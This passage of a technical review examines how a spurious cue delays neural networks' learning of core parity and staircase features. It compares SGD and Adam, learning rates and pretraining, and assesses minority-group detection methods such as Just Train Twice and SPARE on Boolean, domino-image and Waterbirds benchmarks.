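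Vasudeva and colleagues don't count the epochs the network takes to reach a set core correlation, so their training curves are the closest thing to a timing result. The network learned the cue early with both optimizers. With SGD it then gradually learned part of the core and kept the cue, while with Adam it quickly lost the cue and learned the core. Adam therefore seems to have shortened the stage after the network learned the cue.

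#### Starting weights

The size of this gap depends heavily on the random starting weights. Vasudeva and colleagues repeated the comparison with four ways of drawing them. In the table, "spread" is the standard deviation of the first layer's starting weights, calculated from their formulas.

| Starting weights | Spread | Test accuracy, SGD / Adam | Decoded core correlation, SGD / Adam | Decoded cue correlation, SGD / Adam |
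|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal, scale 0.01 | 0.002 | 95.0% / 98.1% | 0.75 / 0.89 | 0.95 / 0.40 |
| normal, scale 0.1 | 0.02 | 96.1% / 97.8% | 0.79 / 0.87 | 0.77 / 0.42 |
| software default (uniform) | 0.08 | 95.6% / 97.3% | 0.75 / 0.84 | 0.54 / 0.42 |
| normal, scale 1 | 0.2 | 89.6% / 97.9% | 0.51 / 0.87 | 0.78 / 0.36 |

Adam was ahead in every row, so the direction of the result is solid. The main result is the accuracy gap of 8.3 percentage points in the last row, but a gap that large is not typical, since the other three rows have gaps of 1.7 to 3.1 points. With the software's default weights, the gap in decoded core correlation is 0.09, only about twice its standard error.

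Adam was also much less sensitive to the starting weights. Its decoded core correlation ranged from 0.84 to 0.89, while SGD's ranged from 0.51 to 0.79. This is plausibly because SGD's steps are proportional to the gradient, so a weak core gradient takes a long time to reshape large starting weights. With very small starting weights, SGD reached a decoded core correlation of 0.75, about as good as the default, but its decoded cue correlation was 0.95, the highest in the table.

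Longer training widened the gap between Adam and SGD. After 80,000 epochs, Adam's decoded core correlation was between 0.94 and 0.96 in all four rows. SGD's had hardly changed, and in the last row it was still 0.51. On this fixed dataset, SGD seems to have converged to a worse solution rather than just learning more slowly.

#### A harder core

Vasudeva and colleagues also raised the core's degree from 8 to 9, using the default starting weights. SGD's test accuracy fell from 95.6% to 83.5%, and its decoded core correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.23. With Adam, accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 94.2%, and the correlation from 0.84 to 0.70. Predicting with just the first bit of the degree-9 staircase would give a core correlation of 0.27, so SGD's hidden layer was less useful than that single bit. SGD's accuracy was also lower than the 90% that the cue bit alone would give, probably because the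 network had fitted accidental patterns in its 10,000 examples as well as the cue.

This large drop from one extra degree makes the missing control, runs at λ = 0.5, more important. Without those runs, the results don't show whether Adam resists the cue, is better at learning difficult staircases from 10,000 examples, or both.

#### Staircases are not parities

The comparison used staircase functions, so its result may not carry over to a core parity. An optimizer that boosts moderately weak signals will do well on a staircase, because learning the early terms helps the network learn the later ones. A degree-10 parity provides no such signal, because the initial gradients on its bits are tiny compared with the noise in any ordinary batch.

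#### Was the tuning equal?

Vasudeva and colleagues tried several learning rates for each optimizer and kept the one that performed best. They don't list the rates or say which measure they used to choose. If they used test accuracy, they would have favored rates at which the network used the cue, because using the cue raises accuracy on their test data. They tuned the optimizers less equally on their photograph datasets, where they took SGD's learning rate from earlier work but tried two learning rates and two weight decays for Adam.

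The learning rate can matter as much as the optimizer. In the parity experiment of Barsbey and colleagues, balanced accuracy with SGD varied by 30 percentage points depending on the learning rate. A fair comparison of SGD and Adam therefore requires a thorough search over SGD's learning rates, and readers can't check that search without a list of the rates tried.

### Why Adam might weaken the slowdown

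SGD moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and moves the weight in proportion to the first divided by the square root of the second. This division removes the gradient's overall size, so a weight with a tiny but consistent gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient. On the first step, Adam uses only the sign of each gradient and moves every weight the same distance.

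#### The proof on Gaussian clusters

Vasudeva and colleagues proved that the update rule changes the learned boundary in a simpler problem, with points in a plane. One class forms a single cluster on the left, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one above the horizontal axis and one below. A vertical line separates most of the points, but the best boundary is bent and uses both coordinates. With ordinary gradient descent in very small steps, every hidden unit ends up responding only to the horizontal coordinate, so the boundary is straight. With updates that use only the sign of the gradient, the units with positive output weights settle along the two diagonals, and the boundary bends. This happens because the gradient for the vertical coordinate isn't zero, so the sign update takes a full-sized step in that coordinate.

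The proof covers a two-layer ReLU network with fixed output weights, unlimited data and sign updates without averaging. In simulations, full Adam improved test accuracy by a small amount, about 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. The simple feature is also not a cue in the parity task's sense, because no second feature predicts the label perfectly on its own.

A more serious limit is that the proof uses a linear loss. This loss falls at a constant rate as the margin grows, so an example that the network already classifies with confidence has as much influence as one it gets wrong. The network learns the core parity more slowly because the majority examples lose influence once it has learned the cue, which doesn't happen with a linear loss. The proof therefore explains how weak directions can survive next to strong ones, but not the mechanism behind the factor 1 − ρ².

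#### What the update rule implies for the core parity

That factor scales the core's whole gradient, so if there were no noise, Adam would divide it out and the free units would learn the core as fast as they would without a cue. At λ = 0.99, this would remove a 25-fold slowdown.

Noise in real batches limits the gain from Adam. When noise makes up most of the gradient, Adam's denominator mostly measures the noise, which shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ²). Dividing the signal by it leaves a slowdown of 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 1.7 times instead of 2.8 times at λ = 0.9, and 5 times instead of 25 times at λ = 0.99. Even this is optimistic, because Adam rescales the signal and the noise together, so the number of examples needed to tell them apart still rises by the full 2.8 or 25 times.

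The experiments on Gaussian clusters gave a similar result. When Vasudeva and colleagues switched from full batches to batches of 50, Adam's boundary became less bent but was still closer to the best boundary than SGD's.

A cue can also prevent sign-based updates from distinguishing core bits from irrelevant bits at the start of training. In the 21-bit example without a cue, the average gradient is +0.00015 on core bits and −0.00012 on irrelevant bits. The signs differ, so a noise-free sign update would separate the two groups at once. With the degree-4 cue at λ = 0.9, the averages become +0.00080 and +0.00053, so the sign update moves both groups by the same amount in the same direction. The signs differ again only after the network has fitted the cue, when the cue's contribution to the gradient vanishes. Even an ideal sign-based optimizer would therefore have to learn this cue before it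 could find the core with such a unit.

With small batches, even the gradient signs are mostly random. A batch would need more than 20 million examples to make the noise as small as a signal of 0.00015. Kou and colleagues dealt with a similar problem on plain sparse parity by ignoring very small gradients, but the tests with a cue described here did not include their method. The update rule gives a good reason to expect a shorter delay with Adam on parities, but the size of the effect will depend on the batch size, and only a timing experiment can measure it.

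### Large learning rates on the parity task

Barsbey and colleagues tested the effect of learning rate on the parity task itself. They trained fully connected ReLU networks with SGD on 10,000 examples at λ = 0.9, in batches of 100, until training accuracy reached 100%, then tested them on balanced data. The networks have three hidden layers according to the main text and two according to the supplement. The paper specifies only that the core parity is longer than the cue's, without giving the lengths.

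Balanced accuracy rose with the learning rate, from 55.3% at 0.01 (a core correlation of 0.11) to 85.7% at 0.75 (a core correlation of 0.71). At the lowest rate, the network had fitted all of the roughly 1,000 minority training examples but had learned almost nothing about the core parity that worked on new strings. Even the best network was far below the core correlation of 0.95 that Qiu and colleagues use as their threshold.

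The 30-point range in balanced accuracy suggests that large learning rates lead SGD to a different solution, rather than only making training faster. If they only made it faster, every network would eventually have reached the same solution, with similar balanced accuracy. Two features of the design limit this claim. Barsbey and colleagues have no runs at λ = 0.5, so they can't rule out that large learning rates improve the learning of parities from 10,000 examples even without a cue. They also stopped each run at 100% training accuracy, although a network trained on parities may learn the rule long after that point. They found that further training made little difference, but they checked this only on an image task.

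Qiu and colleagues ran their timing experiment at a learning rate of 0.0001, a hundred times smaller than the lowest rate here. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because their network, batches and supply of data were different. Still, their delays may have occurred because their rate falls in a range where a cue does the most harm. The most obvious way to check is to repeat their experiment at several learning rates.

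#### The proposed mechanism

Barsbey and colleagues attribute the effect to overconfidence. With a large learning rate, the network's outputs grow quickly while it still follows the cue, so it makes very confident mistakes on the minority examples. As the outputs grow, the loss on a confidently wrong example grows in proportion, while the loss on a confidently right one shrinks exponentially. The minority examples soon make up nearly all of the loss, as if they had been given extra weight. On several image tasks, balanced accuracy correlated strongly with the minority examples' peak share of a batch's loss during training.

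The loss formulas for the parity task show that this would help indirectly. At λ = 0.9, the best cue-only output is 2.20. If a large step doubles it to 4.39, the minority examples have nine times the total influence of the majority examples. But the core's gradient on a free unit falls from 36% to 22% of its no-cue strength, because the majority examples, which also carry information about the core, have almost stopped contributing. The overshoot therefore slows the free units further.

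The gradient on the cue now pushes the cue's output down, which helps the network. Barsbey and colleagues suggest that large steps of this kind effectively reset the part of the network that computes the cue. In the parity task, this could free cue neurons that would otherwise get no gradient toward the core. Their evidence comes from an 18-layer network trained on the colored digits. With a learning rate of 0.1, most neurons that responded mainly to the digit early in training still did so at the end, but neurons that responded mainly to the color often switched. Qiu and colleagues found instead that almost all cue neurons in their parity runs stayed cue neurons. The findings are compatible if a reset needs larger steps than Qiu and colleagues used.

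The two groups also make opposite assumptions in their theory. Qiu and colleagues treat the cue part of the network as settled while the core part learns. Barsbey and colleagues prove a result in which the core part is settled and the cue part receives nearly all of the gradient. Their result describes a network that has already found the core but still uses the cue, so it can't explain how a network first finds a core parity.

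### Batch size and momentum

Barsbey and colleagues varied the batch size and momentum only on images. With the 18-layer network on the colored digits, changing one setting at a time moved balanced accuracy over these ranges:

| Setting | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| learning rate | 72.3% | 92.2% |
| momentum | 68.4% | 91.2% |
| batch size | 68.4% | 90.3% |
| weight decay | 71.7% | 89.7% |

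The highest values are close together, which suggests that some of these settings work in the same way. Momentum overlaps with the learning rate. A momentum of m adds up past steps, which multiplies the effective step size by 1/(1 − m). This factor is 2 at the momentum of 0.5 in the timing experiment and 100 at 0.99, the highest momentum in the image test. Changing momentum without adjusting the learning rate therefore also changes the effective step size. Weight decay combined well with a high learning rate, reaching 94.3%.

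For the parity task, the slowdown factor implies that batch size should matter less with SGD than with Adam. With SGD, a core weight's average movement per step doesn't depend on the batch size, and larger batches only reduce the noise around it. With Adam, larger batches also increase the average step toward the core, because the gradient magnitude Adam divides by contains less noise. If so, Adam should need fewer steps than SGD by a margin that grows with the batch size.

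The following table lists the choices together with the experiment that would be needed to connect each one to the delay.

| Choice | Reported effect | Evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| More layers | same behavior as with two layers | Qiu and colleagues, Boolean tasks | delay at each depth |
| More hidden units | can replace data, steps or luck | Edelman and colleagues, sparse parity without a cue | widths compared with a cue present |
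| Weight decay | cue persists at high λ | Qiu and colleagues, Boolean tasks | time to learn the core at several decay rates |
| Starting weights | large ones hurt SGD but not Adam | Vasudeva and colleagues, staircases, end state | the same comparison on parities |
| Adam instead of SGD | better core learning, less of the cue kept | Vasudeva and colleagues, staircases, end state and training curves | parities, runs at λ = 0.5, listed learning rates |
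| Larger learning rate | balanced accuracy up from 55% to 86% | Barsbey and colleagues, parities, end state | runs at λ = 0.5, training past 100% accuracy |
| Batch size and momentum | large changes in balanced accuracy | Barsbey and colleagues, images only | any timing on the parity task |

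## Whether the Boolean results carry over to images

To check that the delay isn't specific to strings of bits, Qiu and colleagues repeated their experiments on "domino" images, which join two small pictures into one. One half shows a truck or a car from CIFAR, a standard collection of small color photographs, and determines the label. The other half shows one of two simpler objects, which matches the label at the agreement rate λ.

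### Paired images

Unlike parity functions, photographs have no degree, so Qiu and colleagues varied the cue's difficulty by changing what it showed. The easiest cue was a handwritten 0 or 1, the next a handwritten 7 or 9, and the hardest a dress or coat from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. When they trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, from random weights, harder cues did less harm to how well it learned to tell trucks from cars, as in the parity task.

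This experiment can't measure a delay the way the parity task does. The training set has only 10,000 images, and the network's core correlation stayed well below 0.9, so it never reached 0.95, the threshold at which timing stops in the parity runs. The harm is instead a lower core correlation during training, much as in the parity runs on fixed datasets.

The ranking of the three cues is also a convention from earlier work, so Qiu and colleagues' complaint about "ad-hoc" datasets applies here too. A dress and a coat differ from two digits in brightness, texture and area, as well as in difficulty. The ranking would be more informative if Qiu and colleagues had measured how long the network took to learn each cue by itself.

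They also used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Its agreement rate is 0.95. They again compared randomly initialized networks with pretrained ones.

### Pretrained networks

Most work on spurious correlations starts from a network already trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Qiu and colleagues found that such networks were much less affected by the spurious cue than networks with random starting weights. On the domino images, this held for all three cues and across agreement rates.

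A pretrained network often has a very high decoded core correlation before training on the new task. ImageNet includes dozens of bird species and several kinds of truck and car, so the hidden layers already separate these classes. Training only has to give those features enough weight at the output. The slowdown factor still applies to the output weights, and at λ = 0.95 it cuts the core's gradient to 19% of its usual size. But reweighting existing features takes far less time than building them, and the core parity is slow to learn because the network has to build its features.

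Qiu and colleagues object that pretraining hides how networks learn features, and for their purposes they are right. But someone training a bird classifier will probably use a pretrained network, so they care how those networks behave. The parity delay is a better guide to training from random weights, or to tasks where pretraining didn't supply the core feature.

### Finding the minority group from early mistakes

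Just Train Twice treats the examples that a briefly trained network misclassifies as the minority group. Yang and colleagues propose another method, SPARE, alongside their linear analysis. It groups examples by the network's outputs in the first one or two epochs, then samples the groups more evenly in later training. They report that SPARE beat earlier methods by up to 21.1% in worst-group accuracy and ran up to 12 times faster. *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning* (2025) describes such methods as splitting each class into "easy" and "hard" examples and using that split in place of the missing group labels.

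The substitution works only if the hard examples are the minority examples. In the parity task, this holds during the cue-only stage, when the Jaccard score between the hard examples and the true minority group comes close to 1. The dataset caption for this comparison gives the parity cue degree 10 and the core degree 4. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the other captions have the degrees the other way round, and a network would learn a degree-4 core long before a degree-10 cue, so it would have no cue-only stage.

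The overlap score falls quickly if the network leaves that stage or never fully reaches it. The accuracy formulas for the two groups give the share of each group that a network misclassifies, and the Jaccard score can be calculated from these shares. The table assumes balanced features and λ = 0.9.

| Core correlation | Cue correlation | Minority examples misclassified | Majority examples misclassified | Jaccard score |
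|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 70% | 0% | 0.70 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 90% | 10% | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 70% | 10% | 0.37 |

Mistakes on the majority group matter most because that group is nine times larger. A network that matches the cue on 90% of strings and has learned nothing about the core feature already scores below 0.5.

On the hard staircase task, with a degree-10 cue, a degree-14 core and λ = 0.9, there is little reason to expect a cue-only stage. The definition of the training distribution implies that the label's correlation is about 0.20 with the first core bit and about 0.18 with the first cue bit. The core's initial signal is therefore slightly stronger than the cue's, whereas in the parity pair the cue's initial signal is about 16 times the core's. This difference helps explain the low overlap scores on the staircase.

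### Results on the hard tasks

Qiu and colleagues built a harder domino dataset to see whether images could produce the same failure. The core feature is now a cat or a dog, the spurious cue is a truck or a car, and λ is 0.95. The overlap scores again stayed below 0.5.

They tested Just Train Twice, SPARE and two methods that rank examples. One ranking method, CE, flags the examples with the highest cross-entropy loss. The other, KL, flags those on which the first network disagrees most with another network. They assessed how well the ranking methods find the minority group by letting each flag exactly as many examples as the group contains, a number that a user wouldn't know. The next table gives the final core correlations.

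| Training | Hard staircase | Hard domino |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced data throughout (λ = 0.5) | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Data with the cue, no correction | 0.56 | 0.375 |
| Last layer retrained on balanced data | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Just Train Twice | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| SPARE | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Highest loss (CE) | −0.31 | −0.22 |
| Greatest disagreement (KL) | 0.28 | 0 |

All four methods did worse than no correction. On the staircase, SPARE's 0.15 is lower than the 0.21 a network gets by always answering +1. A core correlation of −0.31 means about 35% accuracy on balanced data, so that network had learned to give answers that usually contradict the core feature. Only retraining the last layer on balanced data helped. It recovered about 30% of the loss on the staircase and 54% on the images, so a good deal of damage remains in the hidden layers of both networks.

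The methods did harm, rather than just failing to help, probably because the first network had learned part of the core, so its mistakes were concentrated where that part gives the wrong answer. Suppose the network knew only the first bit of the degree-14 staircase, which matches the core on 60.5% of random strings. Giving its mistakes a little more than 1.5 times the weight of its correct answers would remove that bit's correlation with the label, and a heavier weight would reverse it. A network learns the later terms of a staircase through the early ones, so this reweighting would remove the signal it needs to learn first. Qiu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it would account for the negative correlations.

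### Results on standard benchmarks

The same methods do help on the usual benchmarks. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) lists these worst-group accuracies for ordinary training and Just Train Twice:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% |
| CelebA (celebrity portraits) | 47.2% | 81.1% |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | 68.1% | 72.6% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 57.1% | 69.3% |

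Qiu and colleagues found low overlap scores on all the real datasets they tested, including the last three of these, and they doubt that such methods can help models learn core features better there. The results in the table don't refute this, since worst-group accuracy can rise while the features stay the same, but they do show that useful gains are possible on datasets with low overlap scores.

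In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) fully trained a network on Waterbirds, then blurred each training image and flagged those whose predicted class changed. The method relies on the idea that the network classifies majority images by a shared rule, which survives blurring, but memorises minority images one by one. It flagged 462 images, including 169 of the 240 in the true minority group, for a Jaccard score of only 0.32. Yet retraining with the flagged images rebalanced raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true group labels. The method can therefore work with a Jaccard score below 0.5, at least for a pretrained network that already has the core feature. The experiment is a single run on one dataset.

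Kumar wanted to avoid choosing when to stop training the first network. Researchers usually pick that epoch using validation data with group labels, the supervision these methods were meant to do without. Qiu and colleagues make the same criticism and add that users must also decide how many examples to flag and how much extra weight to give them.

The methods' gains also depend on the baseline. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) report 81.2% on Waterbirds for ordinary training once the classes are balanced, and 86.0% for Just Train Twice. The ordinary baseline on Waterbirds ranges from 57.3% to 81.2% across three papers, and the gain from Just Train Twice shrinks from 14 points to 5. This supports Qiu and colleagues' remark that balancing the classes alone does about as well as more elaborate methods on real data.

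### A 2026 method built on the early cue

Fazla and Hashemi cite the work on parities and staircases for the claim that networks learn the cue sooner, and their method depends on this claim. They train a first network to be as biased as possible. After each epoch, they weight every example by exp(−loss/median loss), so the examples that the network already fits well count for more in the next epoch. They then freeze this network and train a second one, adding the logarithm of the first network's output to the second's output. Relearning what the first network already predicts would lower the loss only a little, so the second network is pushed toward the core feature.

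Each of the two networks gives every example a difficulty score, which is the example's average loss over training. Examples with high scores from the biased network are probably in the minority group, so the method selects those first. It fills the remaining places with majority examples chosen by their scores from the second network. A separate, ordinary network then trains on the selection, which is 10% of the data, and serves as the final classifier.

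With this tenth, the final network reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.9% on Waterbirds. On handwritten digits with color as the cue and λ = 0.995, it reached 83.4%, compared with 74.0% for Just Train Twice. Group sizes help explain the Waterbirds figure. A tenth of the 4,795 training images is about 480, and the minority group has 240, so a selection that includes most of the minority is close to balanced.

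Fazla and Hashemi's theorem gives a condition for trusting the biased network. In the notation used here, the cue dominates early training if ρ times the strength of the cue exceeds the strength of the core. For some initial period, majority examples then have a loss below 0.69 and minority examples a loss above it. The condition has the same form as the crossover between the Fourier gaps, and at λ = 0.95 it requires a cue about 11% stronger than the core. If the correlation of the first bit is a fair measure of strength, the degree-10 and degree-14 staircases don't meet it. Fazla and Hashemi tested four image benchmarks but no staircase or hard domino task, so nobody knows whether their method avoids the failure that Qiu and colleagues found.

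*Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) gives more weight to the risk of a misleading first network, warning that a bias pattern estimated from one network's features may mix the cue with noise and ordinary variation in meaning. The proposed method draws candidate cues from several representations of the same examples and tests each candidate in the network that needs correcting. It keeps that network's hidden layers frozen, so it still depends on their having learned the core feature.

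### Overlapping cues and ambiguous labels

Qiu and colleagues write in their 2023 workshop abstract that experiments on real-world vision datasets validate the framework's "practical relevance". That is a generous reading, because the domino images and Waterbirds are collages that combine a cue from one picture with a core from another at a chosen rate. They share the Boolean task's main simplification, a cue that is separate from the core. Agreement between the Boolean and image results shows that large image networks can behave like a network of 100 units on a similar problem, but it is much weaker evidence about cues that occur naturally.

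In natural data the cue and the core feature often share parts, as with negations in sentence pairs. Such a cue may speed up learning of the core rather than delay it, as the arithmetic for a parity cue on the core's own bits suggested. No experiment described here tests an overlapping cue.

Ambiguous labels cause a separate problem for methods that rely on a network's early mistakes. Suppose annotators mislabel 5% of 1,000 examples at random, with λ = 0.95. A network that follows the cue perfectly will get 95 examples wrong. About half of these are minority examples, and the rest are majority examples with wrong labels. A second network trained with extra weight on all 95 will learn the annotators' errors along with the core feature.

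Qiu and colleagues concede the first objection and leave a version of the dataset with entangled features to future work. In response to the second, they question whether datasets such as MultiNLI and CivilComments are suitable for studying spurious correlations at all, because training on them follows varied patterns that researchers don't yet understand. This is a fair point about controlled experiments, since nobody can attribute a delay to the cue when the core feature itself is in dispute. But it doesn't follow that the Boolean task predicts what happens on those datasets. Their own curves differ from one real dataset to the next, which suggests that no single Boolean task could predict the results on all of them.
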